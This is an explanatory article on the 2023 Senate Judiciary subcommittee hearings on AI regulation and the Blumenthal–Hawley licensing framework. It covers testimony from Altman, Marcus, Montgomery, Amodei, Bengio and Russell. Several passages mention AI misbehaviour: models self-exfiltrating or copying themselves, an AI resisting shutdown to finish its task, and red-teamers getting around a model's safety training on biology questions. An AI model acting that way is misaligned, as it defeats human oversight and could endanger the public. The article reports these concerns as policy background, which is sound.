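# The 2023 Senate Judiciary hearings on AI and the Blumenthal–Hawley licensing framework

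## What were the hearings, and who held them?

In 2023 a subcommittee of the United States Senate held three hearings on how the federal government should regulate artificial intelligence. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the subcommittee. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, was its ranking member, the leading member from the minority party. At the first hearing Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked for a government agency to license the most powerful AI models. That September Blumenthal and Hawley published the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act, a short outline for a law that would require licensing, create an independent regulator and give people a right to sue AI companies for harm. As of December 2026, Congress had not enacted any law based on it.

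The body's full name is the Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, and it belongs to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Senator Blumenthal's office, in *Blumenthal and Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, gives its remit as legal issues to do with technology and social media, including online privacy, civil rights and the effects of new technologies. Six Democrats and five Republicans sat on it in 2023. Blumenthal opened the first session by calling it "the first in a series of hearings intended to write the rules of AI". The main dates of that year are these:

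- 16 May 2023: first hearing, with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University.
- 25 July 2023: second hearing, with Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio of the Mila institute in Québec and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley.
- 7 or 8 September 2023: Blumenthal and Hawley release the framework.
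- 12 September 2023: third hearing, with William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Woodrow Hartzog of Boston University.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's three official transcripts share the main title *Oversight of A.I.* Those for the May and July hearings are dated 2024, and the one for September is dated 2025. Their attendance lists are a rough guide to how much interest the series drew. Thirteen senators came in May, including four from outside the subcommittee. Five came in July, on a day when many were still flying back to Washington, and seven came in September. Blumenthal and Hawley's hearings were not the only ones on AI that year. In *The Future is Here* (2023), the law firm Crowell & Moring counted the July session as the full Judiciary Committee's fifth AI hearing of 2023.

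Sources differ by a day on when the framework came out. Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Blumenthal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023) is dated 7 September. *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*, on the legal blog Inside Privacy, gives 8 September. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023), published on 9 September, says the launch was "yesterday". Kang (2023) reported in the New York Times story *2 Senators Propose Bipartisan Framework for A.I. Laws* that the two senators described the framework in interviews on Thursday, 7 September, while they were still planning to announce it, which probably explains the difference.

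### The two senators

Blumenthal approached AI regulation as an enforcer. He was Connecticut's attorney general for five terms, from 1991 to 2011, and his Senate office's biography emphasizes consumer protection and the national fight against the tobacco industry. A state attorney general sues companies on the public's behalf, and someone who has done that for twenty years tends to ask who will enforce any rule. In July 2023, days after seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, Blumenthal thanked the president and then called the commitments "unspecific and unenforceable". By then he had concluded that the country needed some kind of regulatory agency, and he did not much mind what Congress called it as long as it had money and real power to enforce.

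Hawley had been an attorney general too, in Missouri, where he opened an antitrust investigation of Google. He later promised, in a statement from his Senate office, to keep fighting for laws "to end the tyranny of Big Tech". KCUR's *Missouri U.S. Sen. Josh Hawley Sees Social Media As Anti-Conservative* (2019) covered a letter in which he and three other Republican senators accused Facebook of censoring conservatives, and listed data privacy and internet addiction among his other complaints about large technology companies. He brought the same suspicion to AI, telling witnesses at the July hearing that he had no interest in the companies' profits and that the true nightmare was a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI and were "basically governments unto themselves".

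Hawley's preferred remedy was the lawsuit. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked at the May hearing, in an exchange his office highlighted for the press in *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing, Raises Concerns about Election Integrity* (2023). The Kansas City Star's *Josh Hawley's solution to concerns about artificial intelligence?* (2023) reported that he gave the same answer on social media, children's safety and AI, and quoted him as saying he thought an individual right to sue was generally more effective than giving the job to administrators. This is slightly at odds with the five principles for AI legislation he had published earlier that month, on 7 June. According to Akin Gump's *Senate Republican Introduces Legislation on AI Guiding Principles* (2023), they included both a private right to sue and a licensing system for companies working on generative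 AI. Hawley had therefore publicly supported licensing three months before the framework, though it was never the proposal he talked about most.

Axios' *Scoop* (2023) described Hawley as a right-wing populist who had "enjoyed unusual alignment" with the liberal Blumenthal. Both wanted enforcement through the courts, Blumenthal by giving officials the power to bring cases and Hawley by letting ordinary people bring their own, and these goals were compatible. Blumenthal partly attributed the alignment to their old jobs, saying in September that he and Hawley, as former attorneys general, had "a deep and abiding affection" for the enforcement powers of state officials.

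### Why spring 2023

"A year ago, we couldn't have had this hearing," Hawley said in May, because the technology had not yet reached the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot that answers questions in fluent prose, in late 2022. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press report, describes how teachers panicked first and the worry then spread to false information, copyright and jobs. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a more powerful model. A group of AI experts, including Gary Marcus, one of the three witnesses in May, responded with an open letter asking OpenAI and other companies to pause development of more powerful models for six months so that society could weigh the risks.

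Altman and other chief executives had visited the White House earlier in May, and Altman dined with dozens of members of Congress the night before his testimony. Blumenthal began the hearing by playing a recording of what seemed to be his own voice reading an opening statement. Software had cloned the voice from his Senate floor speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. He then asked the room to imagine a similar recording endorsing Ukraine's surrender.

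The senators had a second reason for hurrying, which they raised at every hearing. They believed they had waited too long to act on social media. "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media," Blumenthal said in May, arguing that it now had a duty to act on AI before the threats became real. Hawley was harsher in September, saying that Congress had in effect handed social media over to the biggest corporations in the world and that the result was "nearly an unmitigated disaster" for children's mental health and for elections. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat on the subcommittee, warned in July that if the Senate did not act soon, its members could "decay into not just partisanship but inaction".

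Much in the record supported that worry. Richard Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, told the May hearing that the committee had just unanimously approved four bills on the abuse of children online, a problem that had waited almost two decades. He also said that Congress was not built for rapid change and that the founders had meant the Senate to slow things down. Hawley complained in July that in his time in the Senate he had heard plenty of talk about the large technology companies but seen "absolutely zero movement" towards a vote of the whole chamber. In May, O'Brien saw no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping AI rules like those European lawmakers were drafting.

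### From a hearing to a law

Committees hold hearings to collect testimony in public. Witnesses speak briefly, submit a longer written statement and answer questions from each senator in turn, and on the Judiciary Committee they do so under oath. Senators can send further questions afterwards, and outside groups can submit documents for the record. In May, these included a report of more than 1,200 pages from the Center for AI and Digital Policy. Hearings also draw the attention of colleagues and the press to a subject, which Blumenthal openly wanted. In September he described the hearings as a means to legislation and said that the way to build a coalition was to spread the information as widely as possible.

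A hearing cannot change the law. It need not concern any particular bill, and a bill can move forward without one, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) explains. Only a full committee can send a bill to the Senate floor, and it decides how much of the earlier work its subcommittees do. Some committees let their subcommittees take the lead in drafting measures, while others do most of the work themselves, according to a separate Congressional Research Service guide to committees (2025).

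Blumenthal and Hawley would have needed several more steps to turn testimony into a statute. Senators who have held hearings may publish a framework to see who supports it, though Senate procedure does not require one. Lawyers in the Senate's Office of the Legislative Counsel then usually help draft the bill, a senator introduces it, and it receives a number and goes to the committee that handles its main subject. Committees receive far more bills than they can take up, and the chair largely decides which ones to consider. If the chair picks a bill, the committee holds a markup, a meeting at which members vote on amendments and then on whether to recommend the bill to the full Senate. Recommending it takes a simple majority.

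Getting a bill through the full Senate is harder. The Senate can take up a bill at once by unanimous consent, but a single objection can block this. Opponents can then filibuster, prolonging debate indefinitely, unless supporters invoke cloture. Sixteen senators must sign a cloture motion, the Senate waits two days, and then three-fifths of all senators, normally 60 out of 100, must vote to limit debate. The Senate can then spend at most 30 more hours on the bill before the final vote, which needs only a simple majority. Supporters may need 60 votes twice, first to take up the bill and again to end debate on it.

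A Democrat and a Republican working together on AI seemed promising in 2023 because most Senate legislation needed 60 votes to advance, and one party rarely holds that many seats. Phillips (2026) wrote in *The debate over ending the filibuster in the Senate* that this was still the rule three years later, when Republicans had 53 seats. President Trump wanted them to abolish the filibuster, and in August 2026 Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* reported that some senators were putting their own positions in writing.

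A bill that passes the Senate must also pass the House of Representatives in the same words. The House considers most of its bills under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds vote. It considers most of the rest under terms that the majority party sets, and these need only a simple majority to pass. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. All of this has to happen within one two-year Congress, or the bill's sponsors have to introduce it again.

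Elections also affect who chairs hearings, because every committee chair comes from the majority party. Blumenthal chaired his subcommittee in 2023 because Democrats controlled the Senate. Under the later Republican majority, Hawley chaired a different Judiciary subcommittee, on crime and counterterrorism. *Democrats Win Senate Control in a Major Blow to Trump* (Elliott, 2026) reports that Democrats won the chamber back in November 2026, so the chairs will change hands again when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

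### Framework, Section 230, licence

The framework never entered that sequence. It is a list of principles under five headings, which Blumenthal called "basically a blueprint" for legislation. The word "Act" in its title has misled people. The introduction to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the September hearing, for example, refers to the senators' "bipartisan bill". Blumenthal and Hawley did write an AI bill in June of that year, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. The framework recommends that Congress clarify that a law called Section 230 does not apply to AI, while the June bill contains a clause amending that law, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*, from Senator Hawley's office.

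Section 230 is a 1996 law that shields online services from most liability for what other people post on them. If a customer posts a false and damaging review of a restaurant, the owner can sue the customer but generally not the website. Chatbots complicate this because the company's own software composes the sentences, so they may not count as someone else's content. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted Congress to settle the question by statute instead of leaving it to the courts.

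Under licensing, an activity is illegal until a public body permits it, and that body can refuse or revoke the permit. Registration only requires a company to inform the regulator. A company with a new model on the scale of GPT-4 would have to wait for approval under a licensing rule, but under a registration rule it could file the details and carry on.

Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, published by Senator Blumenthal's office, has a heading that calls for a "licensing regime", but the sentence beneath it would require companies to "register" with the oversight body. Akin Gump summarised the proposal as a duty to register, while WIRED described it as a ban on working on such models without a licence. WIRED's reading fits the text better, since the framework attaches conditions to the licences, such as testing a model before release, and provides for audits of companies that seek them. It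 does not specify what would happen to a company that failed to meet these requirements, whereas Altman had said in May that the agency he had in mind should be able to "take that license away".

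## What did the witnesses say about licensing in May 2023?

Altman was one of three witnesses on 16 May, and the other two had different ideas about what a licence should be for. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of systems like ChatGPT, wanted outside experts to review AI products before they reached large numbers of people. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted rules for particular uses of AI and doubted that the country needed a new regulator. All three spent most of the session answering questions, so the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript gives a fuller picture of their views than their opening statements.

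### Altman's three proposals

In his opening statement, Altman said the government "might consider a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold. He became more specific when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness to name two or three rules they would make if they were "queen or king for a day".

His first rule would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", revoke licences and ensure that companies complied with safety standards. His second would set those standards, which would focus on tests for dangerous capabilities. He gave the example of testing whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning that it copies itself and gets the copies out of the company's control. A model would have to pass specific tests like this before release.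 His third would require independent audits, so that experts from outside both the company and the agency could say whether a model had met the thresholds, including its percentage score on a given question.

The licence would make the tests and audits enforceable, because a company that failed them could lose its right to operate. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run such a scheme. Altman said, "I love my current job," and offered to send the senator some names.

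Kennedy asked in a written follow-up for a specific list of the tests a model has to pass before release. Altman (2023), in *Questions for the Record*, replied on 22 June by describing how OpenAI made such decisions. A safety board gave extra review to models that were likely to be much more capable than anything the company had released, and models similar to existing ones got lighter checks. For some risks OpenAI set a numerical target, such as the share of responses in a risky category that a model should refuse. For others it relied on judgement, including whether its understanding of the risk had "converged" to a reasonably stable point. The reply was candid about how new the field was, but it did not list specific tests, and a regulator would struggle to revoke a licence based on that kind of judgement.

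In the same letter, Altman supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable models. He compared AI with air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, which already require licences. Licensed companies might have to assess a model's risks before releasing it and adopt the best available security. Because he listed registration alongside licensing, it was unclear how far he wanted companies to need permission rather than just report. He also admitted that nobody had settled how to define these models or how to avoid burdening smaller firms. When he next testified in Congress, two years later, he stressed that ill-considered regulation must not slow American AI down (Fortune, 2025).

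### Marcus and the drug-approval model

Marcus cared most about how many people a product would reach. He told Kennedy that if a company was going to introduce something to 100 million people, "somebody has to have their eyeballs ...". He wanted a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carries out before a new medicine goes on sale. Kennedy called that "a good one" but said he wasn't sure he agreed with it.

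The company would have to submit a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the product's benefits outweigh its harms. Outside scientists would then examine it. In June, Marcus (2023) added in *Replies to Senate Queries* that the reviewers could demand more data and further safeguards, much as academic referees do with a paper. He considered a clinical trial the closest parallel. A small deployment for research would need little more than "simple registration", and scrutiny would increase with scale. He suggested the FDA's organization chart as a starting point, with a commissioner at the top and directors for different kinds of AI or different risks.

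At the hearing, Marcus gave the example of Auto-GPT, an open-source program that let a language model use the internet and write computer code with little supervision. Outside developers had built it a few weeks after OpenAI released plugins, add-ons that connect ChatGPT to other services. He said the program frightened him, and he thought an external agency should ask for reassurance about cybersecurity before anyone released a product like it.

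Marcus also wanted the agency to monitor products after release, "with authority to call things back". One reason was a recent episode in which Microsoft's chatbot Sydney told a journalist to get a divorce and Microsoft left it on the market. Marcus said he would have withdrawn it temporarily, and that the episode had persuaded him to turn from writing mainly about technical questions to working on policy. Recall power would have suited that case better than licensing alone, since a regulator might hesitate to shut a company down over one chatbot's behavior.

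When Richard Durbin, the committee's chair, asked which existing agency could deal with AI, Marcus said that several could handle parts of it, such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission. But he thought the United States probably needed a Cabinet-level organization, because the risks were numerous, the technology moved quickly and someone had to coordinate the work full-time. He also wanted an international body for AI safety, and suggested something like CERN, the European physics laboratory. Altman agreed that global rules were needed, but his model was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear programmes. He thought the United States could set standards that other countries would follow, because it had power over the leading companies and the supply of chips.

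Marcus used the word "licensing" in more than one way. At the hearing he used it in the ordinary sense, saying that a company must make a safety case "in order to get that license". In his written answers he also called for the licensing and watermarking of AI systems "such that liability can be traced". A watermark is a hidden signal that identifies a model's output. This second kind of licence would help investigators identify whose product did the damage, but it wouldn't show that anyone had found the product safe.

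Marcus did not want to stop research. He had signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause, but when Hawley pressed him on it, he said his real concern was deployment without a good safety case. He said a company could try a product on a million people, or even ten million, and find its faults before releasing it to a hundred million.

### Montgomery and the wrench

In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, Montgomery (2023) asked Congress to regulate AI according to how it is used, an approach IBM called "precision regulation". She wrote that the same wrench can help to build a desk or an aeroplane, but the rules for each product depend on what it is for. Under IBM's proposal, the strictest rules would apply to the riskiest uses, which the government would clearly identify. A chatbot that recommends restaurants would face lighter rules than a system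 that helps decide who gets a loan, a home or a job. Companies would tell people when they were dealing with AI, and for high-risk uses they would have to test for bias and other effects on the public and attest that they had done so.

She thought it would be "a serious error" to respond to generative AI by abandoning this approach and regulating the technology apart from its applications. She told Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, that the European Union's planned AI Act followed much the same idea. She also argued that regulators already had authority over many of the problems the senators were describing, and that waiting for a new agency could delay action on them.

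Coons replied that those regulators lacked resources and many of the powers they needed. Montgomery agreed, saying "Absolutely" and then "Correct." It was an awkward concession because her plan depended on those regulators.

Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, raised a harder problem. She said that someone can ask an AI tool for a funny joke and then ask the same tool for something that amounts to election fraud, and she questioned how a regulator that looks only at uses would tell the two apart. Hirono had run out of time, so Montgomery did not get to answer. The law can punish the fraud without restricting the joke, but only once someone has attempted the fraud. A company selling a general-purpose chatbot can't know what each customer will do with it, which is why Altman and Marcus wanted someone to examine the product itself.

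In June, Montgomery (2023) sent the committee *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, which listed the measures IBM supported. She asked for federal rules that would displace state laws on the same subjects, enforcement by "relevant regulatory agencies with technical expertise" instead of private lawsuits, and a way to find gaps where no existing regulator had enough power. The list included neither a licence nor a new agency. In an answer about protecting children, she said that rules should target the companies that deploy AI to the public, and noted that IBM sold few products directly to consumers. IBM's approach would therefore have put many of the duties on other companies, presumably including some of its own customers.

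### Graham's nuclear power plant

Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, the senior Republican on the full committee, got the plainest answers of the day, partly because he cut witnesses off when their answers became complicated. He listed statutes, lawsuits and agencies as the usual ways of protecting consumers from a product, then turned to nuclear power. He said nobody can simply decide to build a nuclear plant, because the company needs a licence and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission governs how it builds the plant. He asked Altman whether the tools he was creating should need a licence too. "Yes," said Altman. "We've been calling for this."

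Graham then asked about an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress". Altman said OpenAI would be enthusiastic, and Marcus said "Absolutely." Graham never asked Marcus the separate question about licences, which Marcus addressed only later, with Hirono.

Montgomery said she had "some nuances" and that Congress should build on what was already in place, but Graham interrupted to ask whether there should be an agency. "I don't think so," she said, which Graham took to be IBM's position. He then asked whether a company should need a licence to produce one of these tools. When she began to explain IBM's approach, he told her it was a simple question, and she answered, "I think it comes back to—some of them, potentially, yes."

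Montgomery could want some licences but no new agency without contradicting herself. Existing regulators already issue many kinds of licence, and she may have meant that they could also license the riskiest uses of AI. Graham didn't give her a chance to explain. He told her he could not understand how anyone could think that "the most transformative technology maybe ever" did not need an agency, and he finished by recommending one that could issue and revoke licences.

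Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, got further with a gentler approach. He noted that several federal agencies regulate cars, covering emissions, road safety and trucking, and asked Montgomery whether she could imagine the need for a nimble agency to monitor AI in a similar way. She replied, "Oh, absolutely. Yes."

Booker wanted this on the record, so he asked Montgomery whether she would encourage Congress to work out "the right tailored agency". She replied more carefully that she would encourage Congress to understand the technology, to have the skills and resources to regulate its uses, and to understand emerging risks, and ended, "So, yes." She said yes twice, but most of her second answer described a better-equipped government rather than a new regulator, so it is hard to tell how much she had conceded. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat who was preparing to reintroduce a bill for a digital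 commission, spoke next and still counted only two of the three witnesses in favour of an agency. Montgomery's June list suggests that he counted correctly.

### Which models would need a licence?

The nuclear analogy leaves out the problem of defining what needs a license, because everyone can recognize a nuclear power plant. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pointed out that any AI law would need a section defining what it regulated, and asked Altman to "take a stab at it".

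Altman gave him two possible tests. The easier one would require a licence for any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, or calculation. Compute is convenient for a regulator because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it only roughly indicates what a model can do. Altman said the threshold would have to change, and could come down as researchers found more efficient algorithms, since a later model might then do the same dangerous things with less compute.

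Altman preferred to define the licensing threshold by capability. Congress would require a licence for models able to do certain things, and less capable models would come under "a different framework". He thought this was more accurate but harder to do. When Ossoff asked which capabilities he had in mind, Altman wanted to send a considered answer later, and The Washington Times (2023) described him as reluctant. Ossoff pressed him, and he named the ability to change people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion or manipulation, and the ability to help create "novel biological agents", such as a new germ.

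The biological test makes sense as a threshold for rare and dangerous systems. The persuasion test is much broader, and it doesn't fit well with what Altman told Hirono about timing. When she asked what sort of licensing scheme he had in mind, he first suggested labels for AI-generated images, then agreed when she pointed out that these didn't require licensing. He said licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for systems on the way to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. He wasn't sure how long that would take.

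When Hawley asked about elections, Altman said that the ability of "these models to manipulate, to persuade" was among his greatest concerns. Marcus then cited early research suggesting that opinionated chatbots changed their users' views. If that was right, GPT-4 might already have exceeded a persuasion threshold for licensing. Congress would have had to decide how persuasive a model could be before it needed a license, and nobody at the hearing proposed a way to measure persuasiveness.

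Altman wanted licences to cover the development of models as well as their release, and he told Hawley that a model should have to pass safety standards before training. But nobody can fully test what a model can do until it exists, so a regulator using capability thresholds would have to rely on forecasts at the start and check them against tests later. It might well end up using compute to decide which projects to look at, even if everyone was worried about capability. Marcus's test, the number of people a product reaches, would be simpler to apply, but it would miss a model that copied itself out of a laboratory before the company had released it to anybody.

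Ossoff also asked whether the law should forbid companies to deploy a system capable of some harmful act or forbid only the act itself. Altman said it should do both, and compared this to defence in depth, the security practice of using several layers of protection in case one fails.

Altman said more than once that he did not want to license every developer. He told Ossoff that new rules should not stop start-ups, independent researchers or open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and modify. He told Welch that the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies. They would be easier to watch because there were so few of them, and he expected the number to stay small because training the best models cost so much. He accepted that a smaller model could "cause great harm", so smaller developers would still have some rules to follow. He did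 not say what should happen if an open-source model crossed the capability line. Auto-GPT, the program that frightened Marcus, was an open-source project built on technology that OpenAI had already released, so Altman's and Marcus's schemes might have treated it quite differently.

### Doubts about the agency

Hirono was the most direct sceptic. She said, "I can't envision or imagine right now what kind of a licensing scheme" could regulate something so vast, and asked whether the witnesses were thinking of something like the Federal Trade Commission or the Federal Communications Commission. Altman told her when licensing would become necessary but didn't explain how it would work. Marcus suggested the FDA as a model, or at least its safety case. He added that the country would probably need elements of several agencies and that he was no expert on designing them. Hirono accepted that more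 advanced AI could do major harm and said senators would have to "put a lot of thought" into any scheme they chose.

Welch supported creating an agency and asked the witnesses what could go wrong with one. Altman said it might slow American companies down, letting China or another country move ahead, and might impose burdens that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't". Marcus agreed and added the risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. He said the result could resemble greenwashing, with an appearance of action and so many requirements that only big companies could meet them. Hawley thought federal agencies were usually captured and had been for a hundred years. He conceded that this one might be different, but he preferred to let people sue AI companies.

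Altman's plan would answer part of this objection, because most small companies would never need a licence if it applied only above a high threshold. But the plan would not stop the largest companies from influencing their regulator, which might depend on them to understand the technology. That dependence could begin before the agency even existed. Altman had just offered Kennedy a list of people who might run the agency that would license OpenAI. There is no reason to think he meant anything improper, and he may well have known the best candidates.

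Blumenthal, who supported tougher enforcement, warned that creating a new agency would not be enough. "You can create 10 new agencies," he told the witnesses, but without enough resources "you guys will run circles around them." He meant scientific expertise as well as money, and he thought both the companies' scientists and their models would outpace the regulators. For every success in government regulation, he said, you could think of five failures. His examples included the FDA and the IAEA, which Marcus and Altman had held up as models.

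Altman's June letter supports Blumenthal's point about expertise. He wrote that OpenAI and other leading developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, were still researching standard tests for dangerous capabilities. An agency created in 2023 would have had to hire people who could judge those tests while the companies were still developing them, and it would have competed with the same companies for staff. Marcus had a similar worry. He told Booker that nobody yet had the tools to detect and label misinformation properly, so researchers would have to invent some of what a regulator would need.

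### What the room agreed on

Near the end, Blumenthal asked the witnesses whether transparency, accountability and limits on use would make a good starting point. "One hundred percent," said Montgomery. Marcus called them a great start and wanted to know how Congress would put "some teeth" in them. Altman agreed, and asked the senators to spend more time on the more capable systems still to come. Altman and Marcus also liked Blumenthal's idea of independent tests with published results, similar to nutrition labels on food, and Montgomery wanted companies to disclose how their models performed and what data they had used. None of the three argued that the industry should be left alone, but a law could have included all of these measures without licensing.

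Much of the coverage made the agreement sound broader than it was. Durbin had said he couldn't recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them", and Fortune used the same verb in its headline for O'Brien's report, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate 'increasingly powerful' A.I. systems* (2023). But O'Brien also reported that Altman and other executives had warned against heavy-handed rules. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, IBM Ask Senate to Act on AI After Past Tech Failures* (2023) grouped the two companies together in its headline and first sentence. Both did want regulation, but readers of the story at BNN Bloomberg (2023) learned only a few paragraphs down that Montgomery wanted to regulate how people use AI tools, not how companies develop them.

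Some senators worried about big companies getting bigger, but it was Altman who asked that licensing not restrict open-source models or small businesses, first in his answer to Ossoff and again in his answer to Welch. Brookings' *Senate hearing highlights AI harms and need for tougher regulation* (2023) instead attributes this condition to the senators, saying that several of them thought licensing would be beneficial as long as it was met.

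Gizmodo's *An AI Skeptic Agreed With Altman* more accurately reported that Altman and "a handful of the lawmakers" seemed to agree on a new agency. The law firm Pillsbury went further, writing that members of Congress had "openly supported" an agency to monitor and license AI, and it named Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker. All four spoke well of an agency, though Durbin did so only in passing, and only Graham and Welch also called for licences. Most of the other nine senators who attended spent their time on different subjects, such as elections, copyright and the languages chatbots support.

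The two senators who later wrote the framework had not committed to an agency either. Blumenthal said in closing that Congress's slowness "may be a reason why we need a new agency". Hawley spent his last round of questions arguing for lawsuits. Three weeks later, he published principles that included a licensing system.

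## What did the July 2023 hearing say about catastrophic risk?

The three witnesses on 25 July 2023 were worried about harms such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of human control over AI. Lawsuits, Hawley's preferred remedy, compensate people after harm has happened, and these harms would be too large for that. Dario Amodei ran Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI, his former employer. Yoshua Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, the technique behind systems like ChatGPT. Stuart Russell had spent a decade studying how people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves. All three had signed a public statement that May which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The senators heard from no one on the panel who thought these fears were exaggerated.

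### Amodei's biological forecast

Amodei grouped the risks by when he expected them. He considered bias and misinformation to be present already, and expected the risk of AI systems escaping human control to come later. He wanted the senators to concentrate on the risk he saw two to three years away, when AI might help many more people misuse biology. He explained in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that isn't on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether AI could supply that knowledge. They found that the systems available at the time could fill in some of the harder steps, but "incompletely and unreliably".

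He did not say publicly which steps, but offered senators private briefings. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), published the next day, gives a little more detail. The experts spent over 150 hours questioning a model through a private interface without the company's usual monitoring, and learned how to get around its safety training. The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level. This was rare in most areas they studied but not all, and larger models seemed more capable. Anthropic thought the help to a real attacker was "likely small today". The company had not yet run what it called a very important experiment, which would measure how much faster a person could work with a model than with a search engine.

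The forecast therefore depended heavily on extrapolation. Amodei said one could roughly measure a model's power by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the efficiency of the algorithms. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was doubling every year. Together these rates imply growth of about six- to twentyfold a year, or 30-fold to 8,000-fold over two to three years. Even if the true figure were known, it would measure what goes into a model, and nobody had shown how much a model needs before it can supply a missing step in a laboratory.

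Amodei concluded that without safeguards, there was "a substantial risk" that AI would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years. When Hawley asked for recommendations at the end, Amodei named 2025 and 2026 as the years to prepare for, with "maybe even some chance of 2024".

### Tests without the word "licence"

Amodei's first recommendation was to secure the supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the finished models on companies' servers. He wanted strict cybersecurity standards for companies like his own, because a thief who copied a model would get its abilities without paying to train it.

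Amodei's second recommendation was a "testing and auditing regime". Developers, outside testers and government experts would test powerful models at regular points during training and again before release, starting with national security risks such as those in biology. Companies had already promised some testing in the previous week's White House commitments, but Amodei wanted Congress to require it for all models and to make passing a condition of release. He admitted that this might slow AI development substantially and said the slowdown "may be a necessary outcome".

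The third recommendation was to fund the science of measurement. He warned that without good tests, the whole apparatus would be "a rubber stamp". He suggested the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that specialises in measurement, as the overseer, and supported a proposed national research facility where academics could study AI.

Amodei did not mention licences in his written statement or, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, at the hearing. But he did describe his tests as "basically prior restraint", and he agreed that regulators would need a way to recall a model if the tests proved wrong. A rule that keeps a model off the market until it passes, and can take it off again, works much like a licence for that model. Unlike Altman's proposal, it would not require the company itself to have a permit to operate. Amodei also left open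 who would make the final decision, telling Hawley he was "very agnostic" about whether Congress created a new agency or gave more authority to existing ones, as long as it acted fast. He can fairly be counted as a supporter of mandatory approval before release, but he did not endorse a licensing agency.

### Bengio's four factors

Bengio did endorse licences, and he had a broader theory of what they were for. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) he identified four conditions behind any major harm from AI, each of which governments could influence:

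- Access: who can use or modify a powerful system, and under what rules.
- Misalignment: how far the system's behaviour departs from what its operators and society want.
- Raw intellectual power: how well it can understand the world and make plans, given its algorithms, computing power and data.
- Scope of actions: how much it can affect, directly or by influencing people.

The factors matter in combination. A brilliant system that controls only a building's heating can do only limited damage, and so can a weak one with access to weapons. If a system has both power and reach, the danger can come from a malicious user, which is a problem of access, or from the system pursuing its goal in a way nobody intended. Bengio compared this second danger to a supplier keeping to the letter of a contract while defeating its purpose, which is possible because no company can write down everything it expects.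 He feared that a capable AI would treat its instructions the same way. It might, for example, resist being switched off because that would stop it from finishing its task.

His proposals followed the same scheme. On access, he proposed licensing companies and individuals who work with highly capable systems. Only licence holders could obtain the most advanced trained models. Because this could concentrate power in a few corporations, he wanted a substantial share of the licensed organisations to have a duty to spread the benefits. On intellectual power, he proposed registering any advanced model trained with more than a set amount of compute. He would have banned powerful systems that nobody could convincingly show to be safe, using criminal law if necessary. He also wanted to limit what highly capable systems could do on the internet.

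Bengio told Blumenthal that by his calculations the right regulation might cut the probability of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of 100", though he did not explain the calculation. He expected bad actors to ignore the rules, so he wanted several secure laboratories, preferably non-profit and spread across allied countries, to research defences against rogue systems. Involving more than one country would also protect against one of them ceasing to be a democracy. In addition, he wanted a treaty and, like Altman in May, an international agency modelled on the IAEA.

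### Russell and the recall

Russell acknowledged in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023) that nobody knew how to write a rule that would prohibit only systems that threatened human existence. A regulator also couldn't approve a standard safe design, as it can with a nuclear reactor, because no such design existed.

Russell proposed listing things that no AI system may do and taking any system that did them off the market. His list included copying itself, breaking into other computers, helping terrorists build biological weapons and defaming real people. A company could not sell the system again until it had shown that the behaviour would never recur. Russell thought that companies, which might go out of business if they couldn't show this, would be pushed to find out how their own systems worked. He doubted that any government could do the research for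 them, since private investment in advanced AI was about ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation.

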